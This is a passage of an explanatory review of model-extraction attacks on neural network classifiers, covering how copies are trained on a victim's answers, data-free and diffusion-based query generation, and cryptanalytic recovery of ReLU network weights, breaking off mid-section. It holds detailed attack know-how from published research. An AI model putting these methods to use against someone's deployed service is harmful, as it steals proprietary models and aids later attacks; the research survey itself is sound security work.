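# Learning-based and cryptanalytic attacks that steal neural network models

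## What is stolen, and how a copy is judged

A model-stealing attack, also called model extraction, uses a machine-learning model's outputs to build a copy of it. The attacker cannot open the model's files and, like any customer of a paid prediction service, can only send inputs, such as images, and record the outputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) gives two reasons why owners want to prevent this. A good model is a trade secret, because collecting the training data, searching for a workable configuration and running the final training all cost money. Secrecy also helps security, because someone who knows the internals of a spam filter can easily work out which messages will get past it.

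Published attacks that steal neural networks fall into two families. A learning-based attack collects a network's answers and trains a new network on them, much as the owner trained the original on labelled data. A cryptanalytic attack chooses inputs that expose the network's internal structure and calculates its weights from the answers. The victim is the network under attack, the copy is the network the attacker ends up with, and a query is one input sent to the victim together with the answer returned. The two families steal different things, and a copy that suits one attacker may be useless to another.

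### Inside the victim, and what comes out

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *a* and computes *Aa + b*, where the matrix *A* holds the weights and the vector *b* the biases. Every entry of the result belongs to one neuron: a weighted sum of the inputs plus that neuron's bias. An activation function then acts on each entry separately. The usual choice in this literature is the ReLU, max(0, x), which turns a negative value into zero and passes a positive value on unchanged. A neuron with a positive value is active; one with a negative value is inactive. With one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, the whole network is

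$$f(x) = A^{(2)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}) + b^{(2)}.$$

Researchers describe the shape of such a network by its layer sizes. A 10-20-5 network takes ten numbers, feeds them to twenty hidden neurons and returns five numbers, which makes 300 weights and 25 biases. The shape and activation function together are called the architecture. Training sets the values of the parameters, which are the weights and biases. Because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the network computes a piecewise linear function. The graph of this function is made of flat pieces that meet at folds, and cryptanalytic attacks look for these folds.

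In a classifier, the last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the predicted label is the class with the largest value. How much of this a victim reveals is up to its owner. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five kinds of answer. For an imaginary three-class victim with logits 2, 1 and −1 on some photograph, they look like this:

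| Kind of answer | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Label only | cat |
| Label and score | cat, 0.705 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | cat 0.705, dog 0.259 |
| All scores | cat 0.705, dog 0.259, horse 0.035 |
| Logits | cat 2, dog 1, horse −1 |

Each row gives the attacker more information than the one above it. Logits reveal more than the full set of scores because adding the same number to every logit leaves the scores unchanged, so the scores determine only the differences between logits. The attacker loses the most information with label-only access, which many papers call the hard-label setting, because the label doesn't show how close the decision was. Early commercial services normally returned more than a label. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision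 confidence values along with the label.

### Four goals, from strictest to loosest

Jagielski and colleagues also sorted attacks by the attacker's goal. Here $f$ is the victim model, $\hat f$ is the copy, and $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$ are their parameters.

Exact extraction requires the copy to have the same architecture and parameters as the original, $\hat\theta = \theta$. Jagielski and colleagues list it as a straw man.

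Functionally equivalent extraction drops the demand on the parameters and keeps the one on behaviour:

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Fidelity extraction asks for agreement on inputs of a stated kind. The attacker picks a distribution $D_F$ of inputs, for instance ordinary photographs, and tries to maximise

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_F}\left[\arg\max \hat f(x) = \arg\max f(x)\right],$$

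the share of inputs on which copy and victim give the same label. The definition allows other measures of similarity, but label agreement is the one that Jagielski and colleagues used.

Task-accuracy extraction maximises

$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D_A}\left[\arg\max \hat f(x) = y\right],$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $D_A$ the distribution of real cases. The victim $f$ does not occur in this formula at all. It has served as a cheap source of labels, and once the copy does the job well, any resemblance between the two is incidental.

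A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on every distribution. Perfect fidelity on one distribution does not imply functional equivalence, because a copy can match the victim on all ordinary photographs and still differ from it on unusual ones.

### Why nobody can recover the exact weights

Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so a copy cannot be judged by comparing its weights directly with the original's. Take a neuron with incoming weights 2 and −1, bias 1 and a single outgoing weight 3. On the input (1, 1) its value is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the neuron contributes 6 to the next layer. If we multiply the incoming weights and the bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the value becomes 20, the outgoing weight becomes 0.3, and the contribution is still 6. The contribution stays the same on every input because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z)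 for any positive c. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) gives the rule for a whole layer, which is that replacing $A^{(k)}$ by $DA^{(k)}$, $b^{(k)}$ by $Db^{(k)}$ and $A^{(k+1)}$ by $A^{(k+1)}D^{-1}$ changes no output, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive factors.

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer also leaves the network's outputs unchanged, provided each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. A layer of 256 neurons has more than 10^506 possible orderings. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, add two other changes that queries cannot detect: merging two neurons with the same weights and bias, and deleting a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero.

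A negative factor, however, changes the function. Multiplying the example neuron's incoming weights and bias by −1 makes its value on (1, 1) equal to −2, which the ReLU sets to zero, and no change to the outgoing weight can restore the 6. So the size of a neuron's weights is partly arbitrary, but an attacker has to find their sign.

Some networks allow changes to the weights, beyond reordering and rescaling, that leave their behaviour the same. Mathematicians have a complete classification for networks with one hidden layer, which allow no such extra changes apart from degenerate cases. For deeper ReLU networks, a general description remains unknown, according to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026). *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) identifies four mechanisms that allow extra changes for some settings of the weights, and proves that, for certain architectures, a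 sizeable region of settings allows none. "Recovering the weights" therefore always means recovering one member of a family of settings. Any member serves the attacker equally well, because they all behave alike.

### How close is close enough

Computers round numbers, so even functional equivalence needs a tolerance. Carlini and colleagues supplied one. Two models $f$ and $g$ are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

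$$\Pr_{x \in S}\left[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here ε is the largest error that still counts as a match, and δ is the share of inputs on which the copy may exceed that error. If both are zero, the two models agree everywhere on $S$, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero. Carlini and colleagues set $S$ to all permitted inputs, with every coordinate between 0 and 1, which is far more demanding than testing on a few thousand photographs. They reported ε for both δ = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.

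Under this definition, how much an error matters depends on the scale of the victim's outputs. An error of 0.01 is negligible if the outputs are in the hundreds, but larger than the outputs themselves if they are around 0.001. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) therefore divides the difference by $f(x)$ and sets the tolerance as a fraction of the victim's output. This relative measure works poorly when that output is close to zero. A small ε also doesn't guarantee that the copy gives every input the same label as the victim. If every logit may shift by ε, the label can still change on inputs where the top two logits are within 2ε of each other. Such inputs are rare when ε is tiny, and they hardly matter for most purposes.

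Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with access to both sets of weights. This means no known method is fast in every case, so a claim of equivalence has to rest on a sample of inputs or on a mathematical bound.

### Two copies of one classifier

Suppose a victim model sorts images into ten classes and labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. Copy A labels 95 correctly and gives the same label as the victim on 88. Copy B labels 90 correctly and gives the same label as the victim on 99. Which copy is better depends on whether the attacker wants accurate labels or the same labels the victim gives.

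It helps to see where the numbers come from. Copy A might repeat 87 of the victim's 90 correct answers, get the other three wrong, and put right eight of the victim's ten mistakes. On the last two images both are wrong, once with the same wrong label, which brings agreement to 88. Copy B repeats all 90 correct answers and fails on the same ten images as the victim, nine times with the very same wrong label. (The figures need at least three classes. With two, a pair of wrong answers always agrees.)

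A has higher task accuracy than B, and is even a better classifier than the network it was copied from. B has much higher fidelity. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) ties the choice to the attacker's motive. An attacker who wants to stop paying for the service prefers A, and one who is studying the victim to prepare a later attack prefers B. A lacks most of what the second attacker wants, because it does not reproduce eight of the victim's ten mistakes.

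No attack can produce a copy that is always right and always agrees with the victim unless the victim makes no mistakes. This victim is right on 90 of the 100 images, so a copy that was right on all 100 would agree with it on exactly 90, and a copy that agreed with it on all 100 would be right on exactly 90. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how much of the victim an attacker has copied.

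A fidelity figure is more informative, but only about the kind of inputs used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on held-out test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, which matters because test data may never reach some parts of the model. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, describes a decision tree with branches that no test example enters, and recommends uniform inputs for anyone who claims to have recovered the function. Agreement on uniform inputs is the right test for that claim, but a poor test of whether the copy is useful. For an image classifier, most uniform inputs look like television static, and the copy's output on static doesn't matter to a customer who wants free labels for photographs.

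A copy that matches the victim's label on every input may still have different weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Extraction meets Distillation* about their own reconstructions, which combine calculated weights with training on the victim's labels.

Terminology varies between papers. Tramèr and colleagues call agreement with the victim "extraction accuracy". *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) uses the same phrase for how well a copy mimics the victim's predictions, but also has a separate entry for fidelity that is hard to distinguish from it. Here, accuracy always refers to correct answers, and fidelity to answers that match the victim's.

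### Where the two approaches came from

The idea of calculating a network's weights from its answers predates the idea of stealing them. In *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, Baum (1991) wanted a better way to train networks and imagined a human expert answering the queries. His networks used threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, so each hidden unit divides the input space along a plane. Baum and Lang describe the procedure in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. It starts with two inputs that have different labels, so some hidden unit's plane must cross the line between them. The next step is to query the midpoint and keep the half whose ends still have different labels. Each repetition halves the uncertainty about the crossing point. Enough such points on one plane give a system of equations for that unit's weights.

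Baum proved that the method works for networks of up to four hidden units, a task already known to be NP-hard for a learner that cannot choose its examples. The proof does not extend to larger networks, where the search can keep finding some planes and never find others. In experiments on random networks with 200 hidden units, however, Baum and Lang found at least 197 of the units in each of five trials. The method succeeded because it could choose its inputs, and cryptanalytic attacks depend on the same ability.

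Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, asked whether a network's outputs determine the network. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, summarise the answer for tanh networks. Under mild conditions, complete knowledge of the outputs fixes the number of layers, the number of neurons and all the weights, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. Flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change a tanh network's output, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), but it can change a ReLU network's output. The proof extends the output function to complex numbers and recovers the structure from the points where the function goes to infinity. It requires the exact output for every possible input, so it establishes uniqueness but gives no practical attack.

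Lowd and Meek (2005) introduced an adversary in *Adversarial Learning*. Their target was a linear spam filter that returns only a label. The attacker starts with one message the filter blocks and one it lets through, and changes one feature at a time until the label flips. The attacker then searches along each feature for the boundary, which gives the relative weights. Lowd and Meek recovered the weights only to find the smallest change that gets a message past the filter, and they said that a perfect model of the classifier was not the goal.

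Tramèr and colleagues moved the problem to commercial prediction services, where they attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. Their simplest case is logistic regression, which returns a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$. Rearranged, this reads

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta,$$

a linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and bias $\beta$. With $d$ input features there are $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ suitable queries settle the matter. For a network with a hidden layer the equations are no longer linear, and Tramèr and colleagues fitted the unknowns by gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks in the first place. Solving for the weights had turned into training a copy. Much of the later work on prediction services kept to training, while a smaller group of researchers went back to calculation.

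### The network as a cipher

Carlini and colleagues gave that second group its name and methods when they argued that model extraction is a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. A block cipher scrambles a block of data under a secret key. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker tries to find the key by submitting any blocks they like and seeing the scrambled results, which can guide the choice of later blocks. Someone who queries a neural network is in the same position, with the weights as the key, inputs as plaintexts and outputs as ciphertexts. The network's layers correspond to the cipher's successive rounds of scrambling, and the attack removes them one at a time.

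Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen-plaintext attacks. Nobody designs neural networks with such attacks in mind, so Carlini and colleagues argued that it would be very surprising if the networks people actually train withstood them. This is a persuasive reason to look for attacks, but it does not prove that every network is breakable. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks on which functionally equivalent extraction takes exponentially many queries.

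Carlini and colleagues also list three ways in which the analogy fails. First, cryptographers consider a cipher broken as soon as they can distinguish its output from random noise, whereas an attack on a network is of interest only if it recovers actual parameters. Second, a classifier is not reversible like a block cipher, because it reduces an image of thousands of numbers to a few scores, so many inputs share an output. Third, networks use rounded real numbers instead of the exact, finite quantities that ciphers use. In the researchers' experience, this third difference matters most in practice, because many steps that would be easy with infinite precision become delicate.

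Real numbers help the attacker too. Cipher designers ensure that changing one bit of the input scrambles the whole output. In a ReLU network, a small enough change to the input changes the output in proportion, until a neuron switches on or off and the slope changes. A network's symmetries also mean that the attacker can recover any one of a family of equivalent weight settings, whereas a cipher's key is a specific string of bits.

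## Training a copy on the victim's answers

In a learning-based attack, the attacker trains the copy on inputs labelled with the victim's answers. This can save considerable money because, as Jagielski and Papernot point out, labelling is usually an expensive step in building a model. The attacker still needs inputs, and published attacks differ mostly in where these come from and how many the attacker sends to the victim.

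### The training loop

The attacker collects unlabeled inputs, sends each one to the victim, and stores it with the victim's answer. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) calls the stored pairs a transfer set. The attacker then picks an architecture for the copy and adjusts its weights by gradient descent until its outputs on the transfer set resemble the victim's. The weights can start out random or come from a public network already trained on other images. Some attacks stop after this training, while others use the partly trained copy to choose or generate the next batch of inputs and repeat the process.

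Once the attacker has saved the victim's answers, they can train ten different copies on them and keep the best without querying the victim again. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses this basic procedure as one of its two test attacks, along with Knockoff Nets.

The copy does not need to have the same architecture as the victim. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with label-only access. One victim was a ResNet-34, a common type of image network with 34 layers. With 1,000 queries, an 18-layer copy labelled 82.3% of the test images correctly, while a 34-layer copy labelled only 79.4% correctly. With 45,000 queries, the 34-layer copy was more accurate, at 96.7% against 95.3%. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the attacker should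 choose an architecture to suit the amount and difficulty of the available data, and give less weight to the victim's architecture.

### What the copy learns from each answer

Training needs a number that measures how far the copy's answers are from the victim's. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x_i)\,\log q_k(x_i),$$

where $p_k(x_i)$ is the probability that the victim gives to class $k$ on input $x_i$, and $q_k(x_i)$ is the copy's. The loss is lowest when the copy returns exactly the victim's probabilities on all $n$ inputs.

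The three-class victim scored the photograph cat 0.705, dog 0.259 and horse 0.035, and a half-trained copy might give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The slope of the loss with respect to each of the copy's logits is $q_k - p_k$, so training pushes the cat logit up with a strength of 0.205, the dog logit down with a strength of 0.041 and the horse logit down with a strength of 0.165. If the victim had returned only the label "cat", the attacker would have to set $p$ to 1, 0 and 0. The pushes would then be 0.5 up for cat, 0.3 down for dog and 0.2 down for horse. Training would push dog down harder than horse, even though the victim scored dog far higher than horse.

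The victim's probabilities carry information about every class, including the wrong ones. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers, and in every paper that compared probabilities with labels, training on probabilities produced a better copy.

Training one network on another's probabilities is known as distillation. It began as a way to compress a large network into a small one for devices with little computing power, as Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, recount. The owner of the large network usually does this, often with the original training data to hand, which the attacker normally lacks. Distillation has one adjustable setting, the temperature $T$. Before training, the attacker replaces each of the victim's probabilities by

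$$\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change, and a higher temperature makes them more even. At $T = 1.5$ the photograph's scores become 0.607, 0.311 and 0.082, so the probability of horse more than doubles and counts for more in the loss. Jagielski and colleagues used 1.5 in their largest experiment, a value they found by random search.

### Images from the victim's own field

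An attacker who wants to stop paying for a service often already has plenty of suitable inputs, namely the ones that need labels. Jagielski and colleagues tested this case on an image classifier that was then among the best in the world. It had 193 million parameters and had been trained on 1 billion Instagram images. The attacker had ImageNet, a public collection with about 1.3 million labeled training images in 1,000 classes, but ignored its labels and queried the victim on either a tenth of the images or all of them.

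For comparison, Jagielski and colleagues also trained the same architectures on ImageNet's own labels, which requires no queries to the victim. The figures below are top-5 accuracies, the share of test images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The victim's accuracy was 97.2%.

| Copy's architecture | Images used | Trained on ImageNet's labels | Trained on the victim's probabilities |
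|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 10% | 81.86% | 82.71% |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 10% | 83.50% | 84.81% |
| ResNet-v2-50 | 100% | 92.45% | 93.00% |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 100% | 93.70% | 94.26% |

Copies trained on the victim's answers were always more accurate than copies trained on the official labels, by between half a point and 1.3 points. Using ten times as many images added nine or ten points, so the copy's accuracy depended much more on how many photographs the attacker had than on the victim's advantage over human annotators. The attack is still useful, because an attacker with 1.3 million unlabelled photographs would otherwise have to pay people to label them, and here the victim's answers worked slightly better. But the copy got little of the benefit the victim had gained from its billion images, and was still about three points less accurate than the victim even after 1.3 million queries.

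Withholding most of the probabilities made little difference. When the victim returned only the five highest, the larger copy reached 85.00% with a tenth of the images and 94.21% with all of them.

### Unrelated photographs

Knockoff Nets showed that an attacker does not need images from the victim's domain. Orekondy and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know the victim's architecture, its training data or what its classes mean. The attacker queried the victim with random images from a different distribution and trained a copy on the probabilities it returned. The victims were complex image networks, on which the earlier method of Tramèr and colleagues did no better than chance in Orekondy and colleagues' experiments. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) lists the victims' training data, which included datasets of bird species, indoor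 scenes and eye scans from diabetic patients.

An attacker can copy a bird classifier using pictures of unrelated things, such as lorries. The classifier's label for a lorry is meaningless, but its probabilities still show how the network responds to the shapes and colours in the picture. A copy trained to reproduce enough of these responses also comes to behave like the victim on birds. Orekondy and colleagues made what they called a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

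The attacker in this scenario still has several advantages. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which examined the attack independently, describes an attacker who draws queries from ImageNet, receives the full list of probabilities and builds the copy on a public pre-trained network. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* reports that the attack worked across different architectures as long as both victim and copy had started from pre-trained networks. Receiving probabilities can also make the copy much more accurate. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a test by Atli and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 victim with 94.6% accuracy. With 100,000 unrelated images, the copy reached 88.2% when the victim returned probabilities and 53.6% when it returned only labels.

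Unrelated images also vary widely in how well they work. Truong and colleagues tried to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy using images from several other collections. CIFAR-100, which has different classes but comes from the same larger pool of photographs, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. The best copy reached 66.6% with SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and 37.2% with MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. SVHN and MNIST probably did so badly partly because they are narrow, since ImageNet is also unrelated to many tasks but covers a much wider range of subjects.

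For an easy task, an attacker can train a fairly accurate copy without realistic images. When Truong and colleagues queried a classifier of house numbers with random noise and trained a copy on its answers, the copy got over 84% of real house numbers right. They suspect that, for harder tasks, collecting good substitute images may cost an attacker nearly as much as training a model from scratch.

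### Making the inputs from scratch

Data-free extraction is meant for the attacker who has no suitable images at all. Truong and colleagues train two networks side by side. One is the copy $\hat f$. The other is a generator $G$, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. Victim and copy both score the image, and a loss $L$ measures their disagreement. Training changes the copy to make the disagreement smaller and the generator to make it larger:

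$$\min_{\hat f}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[L\big(f(G(z)),\,\hat f(G(z))\big)\Big].$$

The generator therefore keeps producing images that the copy has not yet mastered. They need not look like anything.

Adjusting the copy is routine, because the attacker knows all its weights. Adjusting the generator is harder. The attacker has to know how the disagreement would change if the image changed slightly, which depends on the victim's slope, or gradient, at that image. Nobody can compute that slope without the victim's weights, so the attacker estimates it from queries. The method is to query an image $x$, shift it by a tiny step $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$, query again and see how much the loss has changed. With $m$ random directions the estimate is

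$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image. Once the attacker has this estimate for the image, ordinary calculus carries it back through the generator, whose weights the attacker also knows.

A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so measuring the slope along each one separately would take 3,072 extra queries per image. Truong and colleagues measured it along a single random direction, which takes one. The resulting estimate is nearly at right angles to the true gradient, but it always points the way disagreement grows along that random line, which was enough to train the copy. When they reversed the estimate at random half the time, the copy's accuracy never rose above 20%. Using more directions made the estimates more accurate but increased the total number of queries needed. A copy of the CIFAR-10 victim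 needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy with one direction per image and 20 million with ten, because only 31% of the queries went into training the copy with ten directions, compared with 71% with one.

The choice of loss also made a large difference. Distillation commonly uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but its gradient shrinks as the copy approaches the victim, leaving the generator little to learn from. Truong and colleagues instead used the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' logits. The victim returned only probabilities, but their logarithms equal the logits minus a constant shared by all classes. Because the logits of the image networks they tested averaged almost exactly zero, subtracting the mean of the logarithms recovered them. With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the copy reached 88.1% accuracy with the new loss and 76.7% with the old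 one, compared with the victim's 95.5%. On house numbers, 2 million queries gave a copy with 95.2% accuracy, compared with the victim's 96.2%.

*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that these query budgets are in the millions, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. The budgets also exclude the queries an attacker would use to find good training settings, and Truong and colleagues say accuracy can be sensitive to those settings.

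### Data-free extraction from labels alone

*CaBaGe* (2024) reports that slope estimation suffers badly when the attacker sees only labels. A tiny shift in the image almost never changes the label, so the second query usually returns the same answer as the first. The 2023 attack DisGUIDE avoids this problem by training two copies at once and rewarding the generator for images on which the copies disagree. If they disagree, at least one must differ from the victim, so the image is worth a query. The attacker computes the slopes from its own networks and uses every query to train the copies.

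Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, built on DisGUIDE and obtained these accuracies from labels alone:

| Images the victim classifies | Queries | Victim | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.2 million | 95.06% | 90.26% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2 million | 96.48% | 95.66% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 10 million | 95.55% | 85.24% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 10 million | 77.28% | 56.42% |

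House numbers are again nearly solved, while the copy of the hundred-class victim is some 21 points behind.

Nguyen and colleagues were mainly concerned that the copy's accuracy swings up and down during training, because the generator constantly changes the images the copy learns from. In one run of DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy was 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. An attacker with no real test images cannot see these swings and may well stop when accuracy is low. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the swings by carrying features of the generated images over from one round to the next. In each round, they adapt the generator for two steps and then move its lasting weights part of the way towards the adapted ones. In the second quarter of the query budget, their copy averaged 76.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.2% for DisGUIDE's. By the last quarter, the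 gap had shrunk to two percentage points.

Accuracies are difficult to compare across papers. Truong and colleagues reported 89.9% on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, but Nguyen and colleagues got 59.1% when they reran that attack with the same budget. Nguyen's group had not rescaled the victim's training images to the range of values that the generator produces, because a real attacker would rarely know the right range. This may explain much of the difference. Truong and colleagues also got a lower accuracy than published when they ran MAZE, another data-free attack. Their best copy on CIFAR-10 reached 45.6%, well below the published figure.

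### Borrowing a public image generator

Attackers no longer have to start from noise, because diffusion models, the systems behind most text-to-image tools, can produce any number of realistic pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to make images resembling CIFAR-10 and compared them with two collections of real photographs. The victim in the table below is a ResNet-34 that has 93.6% accuracy and returned only labels. The copy has 18 layers and started from public weights trained on ImageNet.

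| Source of the queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the victim's own training collection | 82.3% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| CINIC-10, a related collection | 71.3% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Diffusion-generated images | 66.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |

Earlier label-only attacks with generators trained from scratch had reached 84.5% and 87.9% on CIFAR-10 victims, but each needed 8 million queries. The diffusion images get within about 10 points of that with a tiny fraction of the queries. Oliynyk and colleagues stretch the term "data-free" by applying it to this attack. The attacker has to know what the victim classifies in order to generate similar pictures, and also uses two public networks that other people trained on large image collections.

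Starting the copy from pre-trained weights seems to help a lot. After 10,000 diffusion-generated queries, the pre-trained copy agreed with the victim on 73.4% of test images, while a smaller copy that started from random weights agreed with the same victim on only 43.5%. The two copies also differed in architecture, so pre-training may not account for the whole gap. With the victim's own training data and 45,000 queries, the pre-trained copy was more accurate than the victim, which had been trained from scratch.

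Here too the attacker has trouble telling how good the copy is. The copy made with 10,000 queries scored 95% on held-out diffusion images, 21 points higher than on real photographs. Testing on CINIC-10 underestimated accuracy because its images are harder than the victim's. A copy that scored 71% on CINIC-10 scored 89% on CIFAR-10.

*DiMEx* (2026) argues that generators trained from scratch waste many early queries on inputs that are close to noise. Its attack searches a diffusion model's latent space, the compact internal code from which the model builds a picture, and uses earlier results to decide where to search next. It assumes a query budget typically below 100,000. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes another attack that uses Stable Diffusion similarly and extends to text.

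### Choosing which inputs to query

An attacker with more inputs than queries can choose which inputs to send. In active learning, the attacker queries a small starting batch, trains a first copy on the answers and runs that copy on the remaining inputs. The attacker then queries the inputs on which the copy is least certain, for instance because its top two classes have nearly equal scores. Inputs that the copy already labels with confidence would probably improve it little. Knockoff Nets has a version of this that uses reinforcement learning to pick images based on earlier results. Orekondy and colleagues found that it saved queries in certain settings.

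Oliynyk and colleagues added active learning to their diffusion attack. With 10,000 queries, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 78.5%, slightly more than random selection had achieved with all 45,000 images. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries the gains were smaller, and against some victims the method did worse than random selection. A copy trained on a very small first batch probably selects further images poorly. Small differences in these results deserve caution, because against one victim random selection scored 72.0% with 5,000 queries and 69.0% with 20,000.

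They also tried querying the victim with images altered just enough to change the copy's label, as early attacks did when building substitutes for crafting adversarial examples. On the diffusion images, this usually helped less than active learning and often made the copy worse.

### Learning from inputs that never reach the victim

Semi-supervised learning also trains the copy on the unlabeled images that active learning discards. Jagielski and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, the copy is trained on every image in four orientations, with an extra output that predicts how far the image has been turned. The attacker knows the rotation without querying the victim, so the copy can learn what objects look like from all of ImageNet, even if the victim labels only a tenth of it. This raised the larger copy's top-5 accuracy from 84.81% to 86.17% and made almost no difference to the smaller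 one. The best copy's top-1 accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 62.5% for the same training with ImageNet's own labels and 84.2% for the victim.

The second technique, MixMatch, produced much larger savings on easier tasks. MixMatch guesses labels for the unlabelled images and trains on those guesses alongside the real answers, with altered versions of the images added for variety. The victims were classifiers for SVHN and CIFAR-10 with accuracies of 97.36% and 95.75%, and they returned probabilities. Jagielski and colleagues compared MixMatch with fully supervised training, which uses only the images the attacker has queried:

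| Victim | Method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully supervised | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully supervised | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |

On both SVHN and CIFAR-10, MixMatch with 250 queries beat fully supervised training with 4,000. With 4,000 queries, MixMatch came within 0.3 points of the victim on SVHN and 2.5 points on CIFAR-10.

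The attacker in this experiment, however, already had the victim's own training images, more than 73,000 for SVHN and 50,000 for CIFAR-10, and lacked only the labels. A real attacker would seldom have these images, and images from elsewhere would presumably help less. The low query count is also less impressive than it looks, because anyone who held those images could label 250 house numbers by hand in less than an hour and train on them with MixMatch, without querying a victim. A victim's answers are more useful when labelling takes expertise, as with eye scans that only a specialist can grade.

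## Calculating the weights of a network with one hidden layer

A cryptanalytic attack calculates weights instead of training them. If the victim has one hidden layer and returns its logits, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand on a small network.

The attack has four phases. The attacker first searches along a random line through the input space for critical points, which are inputs where one neuron's value before the ReLU is zero. The network's slope changes at each critical point, and the size of the change gives the neuron's signature, which is its incoming weights up to a common nonzero factor. In the third phase, sign recovery, the attacker determines whether that factor is positive or negative. Once the hidden layer is recovered, the attacker solves for the output layer by least squares, the standard method of fitting linear equations to data.

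The example here is a victim with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

The attacker knows that there are two hidden neurons but doesn't know any of the numbers in the formula.

### Finding critical points along a line

A neuron's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it changes at a constant rate along a straight line. The line crosses the neuron's boundary, where this value is zero, exactly once unless the two are parallel. A long enough line therefore crosses the boundary of practically every neuron. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) calculates how long the line must be for networks without biases. The paper shows that on a line *u + tv*, with *u* and *v* chosen at random, a given neuron's crossing lies outside the range from t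 = −l to t = l with a probability of at most 2/(πl). With 100 neurons and l = 10,000, the chance of missing any of them is below 0.7%.

Along the line, the network's output consists of straight segments that meet at a corner at each critical point. Milli and colleagues found the corners with the same kind of binary search Baum had used for threshold units, but compared slopes instead of labels. Each step of the search adds only one bit of precision.

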